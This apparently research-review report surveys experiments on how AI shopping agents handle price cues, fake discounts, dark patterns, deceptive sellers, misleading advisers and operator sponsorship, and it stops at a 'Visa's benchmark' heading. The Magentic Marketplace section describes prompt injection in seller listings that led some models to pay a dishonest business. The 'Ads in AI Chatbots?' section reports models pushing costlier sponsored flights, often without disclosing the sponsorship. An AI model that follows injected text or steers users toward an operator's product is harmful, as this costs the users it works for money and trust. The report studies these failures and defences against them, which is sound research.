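Sol's lead over Luna is too large to be due to chance. Its lead over Terra is less certain, because a difference of 15 fully correct tasks out of 200 is within the margin of error. Sol's lead also depends heavily on the task. Luna trailed Sol by 27 points as a buyer in the main set but by only 6 with the large catalogue, where Luna did as well as Terra.

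The three models lost credit for poor evidence, such as a missing or incorrect source, on almost the same number of tasks. Most of Luna's extra failures were in choosing a product, carrying out the purchase or staying within its authority. Fan and colleagues counted only the main fault in each run, so Luna may have had more evidence problems that went uncounted because the run also had a worse fault. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the higher-scoring models were better at finding proof, which an agent would need in order to check whether a former price was real.

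No 2026 test seems to have given a large and a small Google model the same shopping tasks. Fan and colleagues tested only Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, both from Google's cheaper Flash line. These models scored 83.7% and 85.0% on the main tasks, close to Sol's overall 85.6%, and both beat Sol with the large catalogue. A lower-tier model from one company can therefore perform about as well as another company's stronger model, even where tiers within a company differ widely.

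*MemoryArena* (2026) gives a similar example. When asked for a gel moisturiser, GPT-5 mini bought the first plausible one for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked at more options and found a suitable one for $13.45. This is a single case, but Gemini 3 Flash, like GPT-5 mini, was one of its vendor's cheaper models, so cheaper models don't always buy hastily.

### Bargaining, preference and fake deals

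Haggling can't help much with a fake deal, because the seller has already fixed the price. In Project Deal, an agent could answer a high asking price with a lower offer, and a weak bargainer lost a few dollars. In the test by Manic, the agent only had to pass over the bad offer. Both tasks require an agent to judge what an item is worth without relying on the seller's number, either an asking price or a crossed-out "was" price. Better judgement of this kind could partly explain Opus's lower buying prices, but Anthropic didn't measure it separately.

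The reported gap between Opus and Haiku on fake deals is wider than a price advantage of about 12% would suggest. Project Deal also had no dishonest shops. The sellers were colleagues, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

Product preference is even further from detecting a fake deal, because a model can avoid the deal simply by liking another product more.

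More checking would help if the clue were in the reviews or on another shop's page. GPT-5 mini made fewer than half as many review look-ups as GPT-5, so it would be more likely to miss such a clue. But if the fake was obvious from the listing, as Manic's description suggests, even a model that checks very little had access to the clue.

In that case, the attraction of a low price may matter more than the amount of checking. Fan and colleagues describe a task where the shopper wanted the highest quality within a limit of $140. Claude Sonnet 5 found two suitable products and had all the information it needed, but it bought the one at $91 with a quality score of 82 instead of the one at $108 with a score of 96. Greater ability in other respects may not protect a model from this sort of mistake. Some experiments have found that larger models fall for more dark patterns, page designs that steer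 shoppers against their own interests.

An agent could also avoid fake deals with a simple rule against very large discounts, which even a small model could follow. The four agents in the Andreessen Horowitz study recommended a more trusted seller over a cheaper one in 72% of 275 comparisons. According to EconoTimes, they avoided the cheaper seller once the discount exceeded 50%. An agent that followed this rule in the Christmas test would reject every 70% discount, real or fake, without checking the old price.

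## Experiments on how models respond to prices, discounts and labels

A model may pass over a product with a 70% discount because it follows a rule against large discounts, because the listing has a low-stock warning, or because a rival product has a better rating. Researchers separate these reasons by changing one feature of a listing at a time and counting how often the model's choice changes. Their listings contain no visible sign of fraud, so the results show which features make a model more or less likely to choose a product, but not whether it can tell true claims from false ones.

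### How ACES tests one feature at a time

In the ACES mock shop, an agent sees eight similar products and buys one. Before each run, software shuffles the products' positions, alters their prices, ratings and review counts, and adds tags at random. The tags mark a product as sponsored, low in stock or an "Overall Pick", which is the shop's own endorsement. Good and bad products are equally likely to get each tag, so if tagged products sell better, the tag itself must be the cause.

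The ACES team then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way to infer preferences from choices. It gives each product a score, U, by adding up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews. The probability that the agent chooses a product is e^U for that product divided by the sum of e^U for all the products on the page. The model uses the logarithm of price, so a 10% cut changes the score of a $10 product by the same amount as that of a $100 one.

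For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds by e^1.06, or 2.89. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. With the tag, the odds become 2.89 to 9, a chance of 24.3%. The table shows how other changes would affect the same product, based on between 3,756 and 3,953 choices per model:

| Chance of purchase, starting from 10% | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
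|---|---|---|---|
| With an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| With a low-stock tag | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| With a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models favoured cheaper products, about as strongly as human shoppers do in studies of individual brands. But raising a product's rating by a tenth of a point increased purchases more than cutting its price by 10%. The low-stock tag, a common part of fake deals, clearly reduced purchases by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its effect on the other two models was too small to distinguish from zero.

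A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the models bought it. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was second or third in the top row. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias persisted when the agents read a plain ranked list instead of a web page, so it didn't come from how the page looked.

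This comparison included only one model from each vendor, and Google's came from its cheaper Flash line. Gemini's strong response to the shop's endorsement could therefore be typical of Google's models, of cheap models or of that version alone.

### What changed in the next generation

The team later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that the models still preferred cheaper products with higher ratings and more reviews. They were also still less likely to choose a product with a sponsored tag and more likely to choose one the shop endorsed.

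Newer agents did better on simple tasks with one clearly best product. Strong position biases remained, though the positions chosen most often differed between vendors and versions. A model update could also sharply change each product's share of purchases, even when nothing in the shop had changed. A seller whose mug was the one a model chose most often might lose most of those sales after an update.

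The improvement on simple tasks may not be due to the newer generation alone, because both vendors' entries also moved up a tier, Anthropic's from Sonnet to Opus and Google's from Flash to Pro. The improvement also might not carry over to fake deals, where the product that looks best is the wrong one.

### Seventeen models and thirty people

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, enough to compare tiers within a vendor. It covered more than 80,000 choices and used the ABxLab system to rewrite a shop's pages. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. The 50 pairs of products were similar in price and rating.

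In two-thirds of the setups, the team added a sentence, called a nudge, under one product's title to encourage or discourage a purchase. The ten nudges included a best-seller claim, an endorsement from the review site Wirecutter, free shipping and an offer that would end within the hour. Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the same pairs of products.

The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that the agent chose a product, in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers gave both products the same rating and price.

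| | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 73.8 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 36.6 | 28.2 | 3.7 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1 | 21.2 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 | −5.7 |
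| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

Averaged over all the features, people's choices shifted by about 7 points. Every model's shifted by more, from about 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to about 31 for Claude Sonnet 4. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are strongly biased choosers. That is too harsh a judgment of how the models respond to ratings, since consistently choosing the better-rated of two similar products is sensible, even if ratings are an imperfect guide to quality. The models' responses to the nudges are better evidence of bias, although free shipping and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" are real benefits. The Wirecutter endorsement had the largest effect of the ten nudges.

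Nudges mattered mainly when products had equal ratings and prices. GPT-5's choices shifted by only 13 points when ratings and prices differed, but by 53 when they were equal. When they were equal, all ten nudges, including the one-hour deadline, had a detectable effect on the average model.

The larger models responded more to nudges in the equal conditions, the opposite of what the No Hacks result for Opus might suggest. The effect shrank with each smaller tier of GPT-5, Gemini, GPT-4.1 (57, 42 and 0 points) and GPT-4o (62 and 12). The two Claude models also fit the pattern, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was a generation older than Claude Sonnet 4 as well as smaller.

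The smaller models weren't more sceptical, however; many of them chose by position. All else equal, GPT-4.1 Nano's chance of choosing a product was 93 points higher if it had viewed that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 43 points lower. In the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families, position had a stronger effect on the smaller model than on the larger one, though only slightly for Google.

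Price had more influence when ratings were equal. A lower price then raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 76 percentage points, compared with 50 for GPT-5 Mini. In a separate test of price gaps, choices shifted only modestly even when one product cost twice as much as its rival. The researchers infer that a small price advantage is often enough to change a model's choice and that a larger one adds little. If models treat discounts similarly, "70% off" might influence their choices hardly more than "20% off".

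The user's preferences changed the results most. Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, and the effect of expert endorsements almost disappeared. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed them nearly every time and largely ignored price and rating. Instructions mattered far more here than for the bargaining agents in Project Deal. A shopper who asks for "the best deal" may therefore be giving the model the preference that a fake deal exploits.

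### What a label is worth in dollars

A choice rate shows how often a model chooses a labelled product at a particular price, but it can't show how strong the label's effect is once the model chooses that product every time. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) solved this by raising the price of the labelled product until the model chose it only half the time. They call the extra cost the label's price-equivalent. Their main dataset has 113,472 runs with seven models. In each run, a model chose between two matched pairs of headphones or two matched coffee machines.

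Take headphones that cost $130, with the added sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the labelled product in all 144 runs. The researchers then raised its price in steps. At 12% extra, or $145.60, GPT-4o still chose it more than half the time, but at 18% extra, or $153.40, it did so less than half the time. A straight line between those two results crosses the halfway mark at 12.9%:

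$130 × 0.129 = $16.77

The sentence therefore made up for about $17 of extra cost (95% range: $14 to $22). A neutral sentence also won nearly every run at equal prices, but it was worth only 2%, or $2.60. In a test of whether the model was responding to the claim itself, a best-seller sentence still carried a 10.6% premium over a neutral sentence of the same length.

A model can choose one label more often than another, yet accept a smaller premium for it. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but it would pay only 1.6% more for them. It chose a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over one that "1 out of 10 buyers returns", which states the same fact, only 72% of the time, but it would pay 22.3% more for the favourable wording. The fake-deal rate, such as Haiku's 60%, also doesn't measure how much extra a model would pay for a false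 saving.

The audit included a stronger and a weaker model from both OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Price-equivalent for headphones | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 10.4% | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| Chosen by over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Favourable wording of return rate | 22.3% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 9.3% |
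| Only a few left | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0 or less | 0.0% |
| *How often the model chose the dearer of two identical products, at 10% extra* | *1%* | *35%* | *1%* | *18%* |

OpenAI's larger model gave up more money than its smaller one for every label except low stock, while Anthropic's larger model gave up less than its smaller one. In the last row, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini sometimes paid 10% more for the same product with no label, which the larger models almost never did. This complicates both comparisons, because the price-equivalent depends on how strongly a model responds to price as well as to the label.

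Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, was an extreme case. It kept choosing the best-selling headphones even when they cost more than twice as much as the others. Buecheler and colleagues don't treat this as strong persuasion, because Nova Micro also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time. They excluded Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from the cross-model claims because it picked the first product about 97% of the time. In this audit, the larger models differed from the smaller ones most clearly in their ability to pay attention to price.

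The results for Claude Sonnet seem to contradict Cherep and colleagues, who found Claude Sonnet 4 the most easily swayed of 17 models. Prices explain much of the difference. In the audit too, Claude Sonnet favored expert-endorsed products when prices were equal, but it stopped choosing them once they cost about 1.6% more. Even at equal prices, it chose the low-stock product only 19% of the time.

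These percentages are less exact than one would expect from the number of runs, because each category had only six pairs of products. For the claim of 10,000 customers, GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 10% for one pair to more than 26% for another. The broad order of the labels is more reliable, and most of it reappeared with the coffee machines.

### Small changes in wording, format and effort

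A shop can change a model's choice without altering the product or its price. In one ACES experiment, the team recorded how often a model chose each of eight products over 200 runs. The team then asked a second AI model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and repeated the runs with the same sequence of positions. On average, the rewritten product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

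The averages include many rewrites that had little effect and a few that had large effects. Three-quarters of the combinations of model and product category showed no statistically significant change. But a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mousepad gained 21.8 with GPT-4.1 and a pack of toilet paper gained 15.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.

Buecheler and colleagues tested 12 truthful versions of one headphone description, all with the same facts and sales claims. Across these versions, GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. Rewording the instruction to the model without changing its meaning shifted the value of strong labels by up to about 8 points.

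Models respond to some of what a claim means. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, but a version naming suitable experts was worth 21.6%. GPT-4o responded the same way whether a figure appeared as a percentage or a fraction, so general confusion about numbers is a less likely explanation for its strong reaction to the two descriptions of the return rate.

The format of the data can matter as much as the wording. The same researchers tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that outputs a probability for each option instead of writing text. When they gave Jev the listings as structured data rather than ordinary text, the value of the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. Results from one page format may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves with another.

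Reasoning effort also changes how much a listing's position matters. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models, at varying levels of effort, with field data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more widely than people, but some were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page. Higher effort reduced this gap in every model that had it. Position affected the agents' choices mainly at lower effort. Some of the position bias in small models could therefore come from how little they reason before choosing.

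### What to expect from a false saving

ACES, ABxLab and the price-equivalent audit varied the price the shopper would pay but did not test a crossed-out reference price beside it. In *Research*, an article for Harvard Business Review, Sabbah and Acar (2026) report a test closer to the fake deal. They tested eight common promotional devices on four AI models and found that only product ratings consistently influenced the models much as they influence people. Crossed-out prices and scarcity claims had inconsistent or negative effects. Sabbah and Acar advise sellers to treat each model as a separate market, and warn that more advanced agents may penalise obvious marketing.

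Opus's perfect score could therefore come from a general tendency to avoid products with crossed-out prices. The finding also makes it less likely that the discount label alone explains why the nine No Hacks models bought so many fake deals. The models may have chosen those products because of the selling price.

The ACES results give a rough idea of how much a low price could explain. Suppose an agent chooses among four products that are alike except that the fake deal costs 20% less than the others. Claude Sonnet 4's response to price would multiply the fake deal's odds by 0.8^−1.623, or 1.44. Its chance of purchase would rise from 25% to 1.44 / (1.44 + 3), or 32%. GPT-4.1 would also buy it 32% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 35%. Those rates are close to the 37% in the No Hacks test, even though the calculation leaves out the "was" price. A low price can't be ruled out as the explanation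 without the products' actual prices.

If the fake deal costs the same as its rivals, the label may decide the choice. Larger models would then be more likely to fall for it, judging by their stronger response to nudges in the 17-model study. If the fake deal costs more than its rivals, smaller models should choose it more often, because they are more willing to pay extra for nothing. Opus's perfect score and Haiku's reported 60% would fit the second case better.

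The low-stock claim that often accompanies a false saving probably adds little. It was worth at most 2% to any of the six models that Buecheler and colleagues compared, and it made Claude Sonnet less likely to buy. When they combined a scarcity claim with an endorsement and a best-seller claim, they found no sign that the claims strengthened one another, but with only six pairs of products they could have missed a moderate effect.

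The same method could directly measure how a false saving affects a model's choice. A tester could offer two identical sweaters at $60, add "was $199" to one, and raise that sweater's price until the model chose it half the time. If that happened at $66, the crossed-out price would be worth $6 to the seller. Repeating the test with a believable former price, such as $75, would show whether an absurd saving affects the model less than a plausible one.

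## Experiments with deceptive shops, sellers and advisers

Unlike a genuine lower price or better rating, a fake deal gives a shopping agent false information. Several research teams have tested how agents respond when a shop, a seller, an adviser or the company running the agent tries to mislead them. In the largest test, tricks worked better on larger models, the opposite of what one might expect from Opus's perfect score on the fake deal.

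### Dark patterns in DECEPTICON

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2026) gave AI agents 700 web tasks, each with a dark pattern on the page. The tricks in 100 tasks came from saved copies of real websites. AI models generated the other 600 tasks, and people checked that each trick worked as intended and that an agent could still finish the task. In one example, the agent has to buy a bouquet for under $30 from a shop that has already ticked the box for premium shipping. Every trick was avoidable, and agents had up to 15 steps per task.

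The researchers recorded separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the trick worked. An agent that buys the right bouquet but leaves the premium shipping ticked counts in both totals. The table shows how often the tricks worked on the generated tasks, overall and for four of the six types:

| | All six types | False urgency | Popularity claims | Hidden extras | Obstruction |
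|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 70.8% | 90.0% | 81.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 76.8% | 88.6% | 62.5% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 87.5% | 93.3% | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 71.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 50.0% | 94.1% | 86.2% | 91.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 59.6% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 85.7% |
| People | 31.0% | 22.7% | 17.7% | 54.5% | 44.0% |

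On average, the tricks worked on the six agents in 71% of attempts at the generated tasks and 66% of attempts on the real sites, compared with 31% and 33% for the 200 people in the study. When the team removed the tricks from the generated tasks, the agents completed almost all of them and never took the unwanted action, so the websites themselves did not cause the failures.

Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 used different browsing software from the other four agents, so the table isn't a fair ranking of vendors. Among the four that shared software, Google's larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell for tricks 1.6 points more often than the cheaper Flash, well within the margin of error of about 5 points. GPT-5 fell for them 8 points less often than the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted urgency better than those four but did worst of all on popularity claims, so a model's resistance can depend on the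 type of trick.

### Model size and reasoning

Cuvin and colleagues measured the effect of model size using four versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The four versions have published sizes and the same training data.

| Parameters | Tricks that worked |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 43.8% |
| 7 billion | 58.8% |
| 32 billion | 72.6% |
| 72 billion | 73.7% |

These figures come from the paper's chart. Its text gives 38.5% for the smallest model, but the trend is upward with either figure. Nearly all of the increase came between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and more than doubling the size after that added only a percentage point. The trend may not continue among even larger models.

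More reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the share of tricks that worked rose from about 38% to 71%. With o3, the share differed by only 3 points between low and high effort, which the researchers don't count as an increase.

Cuvin and colleagues argue that the abilities that make an agent more capable also make it easier to manipulate, because a model that reasons for longer gives more weight to the dark pattern's message. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up promoted Air Fryer B with a warning to get it before it was gone. With 256 reasoning tokens, the model dismissed the pop-up as marketing and later chose another product. With about 16,000, it also closed the pop-up, but then began treating the promotion as a possible sign of quality and bought Air Fryer B.

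At least part of the trend could have a simpler cause, which is that a small model may get stuck before the trick has a chance to work. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of the tasks and fell for 43.8% of the tricks. Even if no attempt did both, that adds up to 55.5%, so at least 44.5% of its attempts did neither. Among the attempts that got somewhere, the trick worked at least this often:

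43.8 / 55.5 = 79%

The largest model completed 38.6% of the tasks and fell for 73.7% of the tricks. These figures total more than 100%, so the model may have completed the task, fallen for the trick, or done both in every attempt. In that case, the trick worked in 74% of the attempts where the model managed to use the site. The smallest model may therefore have been just as easy to trick as the largest whenever it managed to use the site. The reasoning test has the same weakness, because at the lowest limit Gemini 2.5 Flash neither completed the task nor fell for the trick in at least 45% of its attempts.

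### Comparison with the fake-deal result

The DECEPTICON trend and Opus's zero can both be right, because they mostly concern different tricks. To avoid a fake deal, an agent only has to choose another product. In DECEPTICON, it may have to untick a box, find a hidden charge or persist with an account page that makes cancelling difficult. The two types most like a fake deal, false urgency and popularity claims, make up 190 of the 600 generated tasks. The size comparison combines all six types, so the other four could account for much of the increase.

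One recorded failure, however, closely resembles a fake deal. An agent had to choose between two air fryers, both priced at $882.90, but the shop claimed to have reduced one of them from $1,669.99. The agent chose that one as the better value, although only the supposed 47% discount favoured it. Cuvin and colleagues give this as an example of a common error, in which the agent believes whatever it reads on the page. In another kind of failure, the agent recognised the deception but still reasoned its way to the wrong choice.

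DECEPTICON included no Opus or Haiku model, so Opus could still be unusually good at spotting false bargains. But the Qwen results make it harder to attribute such an ability to size alone. They also fit the 17-model ABxLab experiment, in which larger models responded more strongly to nudges when products were otherwise equal. If size increases susceptibility, something else about Opus, such as its training or a habit of avoiding large discounts, must have outweighed that effect.

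Adding a second model to watch for tricks may help more than switching the shopping model. For four of the agents, Cuvin and colleagues gave another model the screenshot and asked it to point out any dark pattern. This reduced the tricks' success by an average of 28.6%, compared with 12% for a warning in the agent's instructions. It helped most against false urgency, where the tricks' success rate fell to less than a fifth of its original level. A finished shopping product with such a check could therefore do much better than the model alone.

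The commercial models in DECEPTICON are now old. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2, Anthropic to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google to Gemini 4. Across all the tricks, GPT-5 did modestly better than GPT-4o, which suggests that newer models may do somewhat better, but GPT-5 still fell for more than twice as many tricks as people did.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), the deception came from sellers. The team, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market where customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for orders. For the manipulation test, a business added false material to its description. Some versions had invented awards, reviews or popularity figures, and others made alarming claims about competitors. The most aggressive versions contained text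 written to look like instructions to the customer's agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. Microsoft's web announcement, *Magentic Marketplace*, credits this result to Claude Sonnet 4, but the announcement's own chart and the paper both label it Sonnet 4.5. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, sent every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid it more often when it invented awards or reviews, the tactics most like a fake deal.

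GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the strongest prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. The commercial models don't divide neatly by size, although Bansal and colleagues describe a clear divide by size and capability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, did far better than GPT-4o, once OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4.1 was from a newer generation than GPT-4o, which could explain the gap between them. Small size better explains the results of the two open models, which were as recent as most of the others.

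Another open model, Qwen3-14B, sent little money to dishonest businesses because it rarely managed to pay anyone, so its low rate of being cheated is misleading. It often stopped before completing a payment, or generated criticism of its own wrong actions while still carrying them out. The newer Qwen3-4B is smaller but could complete purchases, and dishonest businesses took advantage of it. In DECEPTICON, too, the smallest model may have seemed safer because it often failed to finish its tasks.

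An agent that resisted false claims, such as an invented award, could still miss a better price from a business that replied later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer it received more than nine times out of ten, without waiting to compare it with others. Every model did this to some degree.

Microsoft later tested bargaining with much stranger deceptions in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Each model sold coffee beans to an agent that used absurd pretexts to demand a low price. AI had generated about 30,000 of these pretexts from Wikipedia articles on subjects ranging from negotiation to climate science. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold the beans for less than they were worth to it in 0.2% of negotiations, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. The models handled ordinary pressure tactics well, which Huang and colleagues attribute to how often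 those tactics appear in training data.

The 37% average in the No Hacks test doesn't fit well with the idea that familiarity protects a model, since consumer advice often warns about false discounts and they should therefore be among the easier tricks to resist. But a buyer with no price history has to judge whether the old price was ever real, while a seller's agent that rejects a bad price has a clear number to compare it with.

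Neither Microsoft test compared two current Claude models of different tiers. Sonnet 4.5's result is good evidence that one Anthropic model could resist dishonest sellers, but it isn't evidence of how Haiku would behave. The commercial models in both tests now have successors.

### Misleading advisers

An agent may also get bad information from another AI model that claims to be helping. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell good advice from bad, an ability they called vigilance. The February version of the study used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One model played while another gave advice, either to help it solve the puzzle or to make it fail.

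The score for resisting bad advice could range from −1, for a model that always gave in, to 1, for one that always resisted. GPT-5 scored 0.76, and the other four models scored between −0.36 and −0.52. Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, scored lowest, although it solved 98% of the puzzles alone. Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 28% alone but resisted slightly better than Grok. Across the five models, Robinson and colleagues found no detectable link between skill at the game and vigilance. If shopping works the same way, a model's good results with honest shops don't reliably predict how it will handle a dishonest one.

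A revision in October added online shopping and newer AI models. The agent had to pick the best deal from text listings modelled on real ones for cars, computers and other goods. In one example, the misleading adviser recommended a classic convertible at about half the price of similar cars. A helpful adviser pointed out that the price was suspiciously low. This is close to a fake deal, although the bait is the low price rather than a crossed-out price.

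| Share of tasks in which the model chose the best deal | No adviser | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 20% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67% | 10% | 90% |

The misleading adviser cut the average success rate from 68% to 22%. With four listings, as in the example, picking at random would succeed 25% of the time. A failure means only that the model missed the best deal. Opus succeeded in 30% of tasks, but in some of the rest it might have bought an overpriced but genuine product rather than the suspicious one.

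Opus 4.8 tied for the best result under misleading advice, but this is weak evidence of an advantage. The rates with an adviser are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten tasks per model, and the gap between three successes in ten and one in ten could easily be chance. Of the other two new tasks, Opus did best at choosing between versions of computer code, where it dropped from 70% to 60%, the smallest loss of the six models. It did worst at finding a safe download among malicious websites, where it dropped from 75% to zero.

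These results weaken the case that Opus resists deception in general. A misleading adviser cut Opus 4.8's success at shopping by 40 points, even though the model belonged to a higher tier than Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The No Hacks test may have used a newer version, since Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have both come out after 4.8. Opus also faced a shop's offer in that test without an adviser arguing for it, which is probably an easier test.

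The models often followed the bad advice even though they could recognise a poor choice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to estimate the value of each option in the shopping task, they gave average scores of −0.48 to the option the misleading adviser favoured and +0.65 to the best option. Warning the models that the adviser might be dishonest raised their success rate from 22% to 50%. A more elaborate procedure based on their own value estimates raised it to 67%, almost as high as without an adviser.

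Both methods also made the models more reluctant to follow good advice. With a helpful adviser, the success rate fell from 92% to 72%. A rule against large discounts similarly makes models reject some genuine deals.

### Pressure from the agent's operator

A shopping agent can also make a bad recommendation because the company running it has asked for one. Wu and colleagues (2026), at Princeton and the University of Washington, tested 23 models for this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, and most recommended a more expensive sponsored flight. The models acted as assistants on a travel site, which told them which airlines were sponsors in the system prompt, the operator's instructions that the user normally doesn't see. The user asked for help getting to Mumbai. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and another on a similar schedule cost $500 to $700.

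The model in this test could see both prices, with the sponsored flight costing about twice as much, and no seller deceived it. It had to choose between the operator's interest and the user's, and companies generally train models to give the system prompt priority. A model that spots false discounts very well could still recommend the expensive flight, and one that follows instructions more faithfully might do so more often. Opus's avoidance of the fake deal therefore does not indicate how it would behave as the assistant of a shop with products to promote.

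Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment in May with ten open-weight models and two of the original OpenAI models. They ran each model 100 times. Of the four OpenAI models in the original study, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were still available to them. The results for nine of the 12 models show how little size or vendor explained:

| Vendor | Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
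|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-9B | 81% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-35B | 73% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-VL-8B | 29% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 48% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 45% |
| Google | Gemma 4 E4B | 45% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 44% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-mini | 17% |

Two Alibaba models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, differed by 52 points. Google's two models differed by one point, although one was several times larger. With 100 runs per model, the margin of error is about 10 points, so most of the models in the middle of the table are effectively tied. One of the smallest models had the lowest rate.

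GPT-4o's rate was well below the rate of about 71% implied by the original study. Maier and colleagues think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had since changed the model it called GPT-4o. If so, even an exact repeat of a test may use a different model.

The rerun also produced a false low score. In an early version, the AI model that Maier and colleagues used to classify the answers reached its length limit before giving a verdict, which made the sponsored-flight rate appear to be only 4.7%. After they fixed this and two other faults, the average for the open-weight models was 47%. Any automated test can have such errors, so a surprisingly good score like Opus's is worth checking against a sample of the answers.

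In a second experiment, the user asked to book the cheaper flight by name. GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored alternative 79% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 71% of the cases where it did so, GPT-4o didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. When the user hadn't yet chosen a flight, GPT-4o, the newer model, was less likely than GPT-3.5 Turbo to recommend the sponsored one.

In the first experiment, a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation reduced the sponsored-flight rate from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. Most users could not get as large a reduction by switching from one of the 12 models to another. A comparison table would help less against a fake deal, because the false "was" price could appear in the table as fact.

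## Tests of complete purchases and of shopping assistants in use

Shoppers often have only a rough idea of what they want, and an agent has to find out the rest before it can buy the right product. On 5 November 2026, Visa (2026) released a benchmark that covers this task from the first request to the decision to buy. The AI models failed 42.8% of the runs. In September, two smaller companies, Podqi and Product.ai, published or ran tests that asked finished assistants such as ChatGPT where to shop and what products cost. The vendors rank in quite different orders across the three tests, none of which measured fake deals.

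### Visa's benchmark

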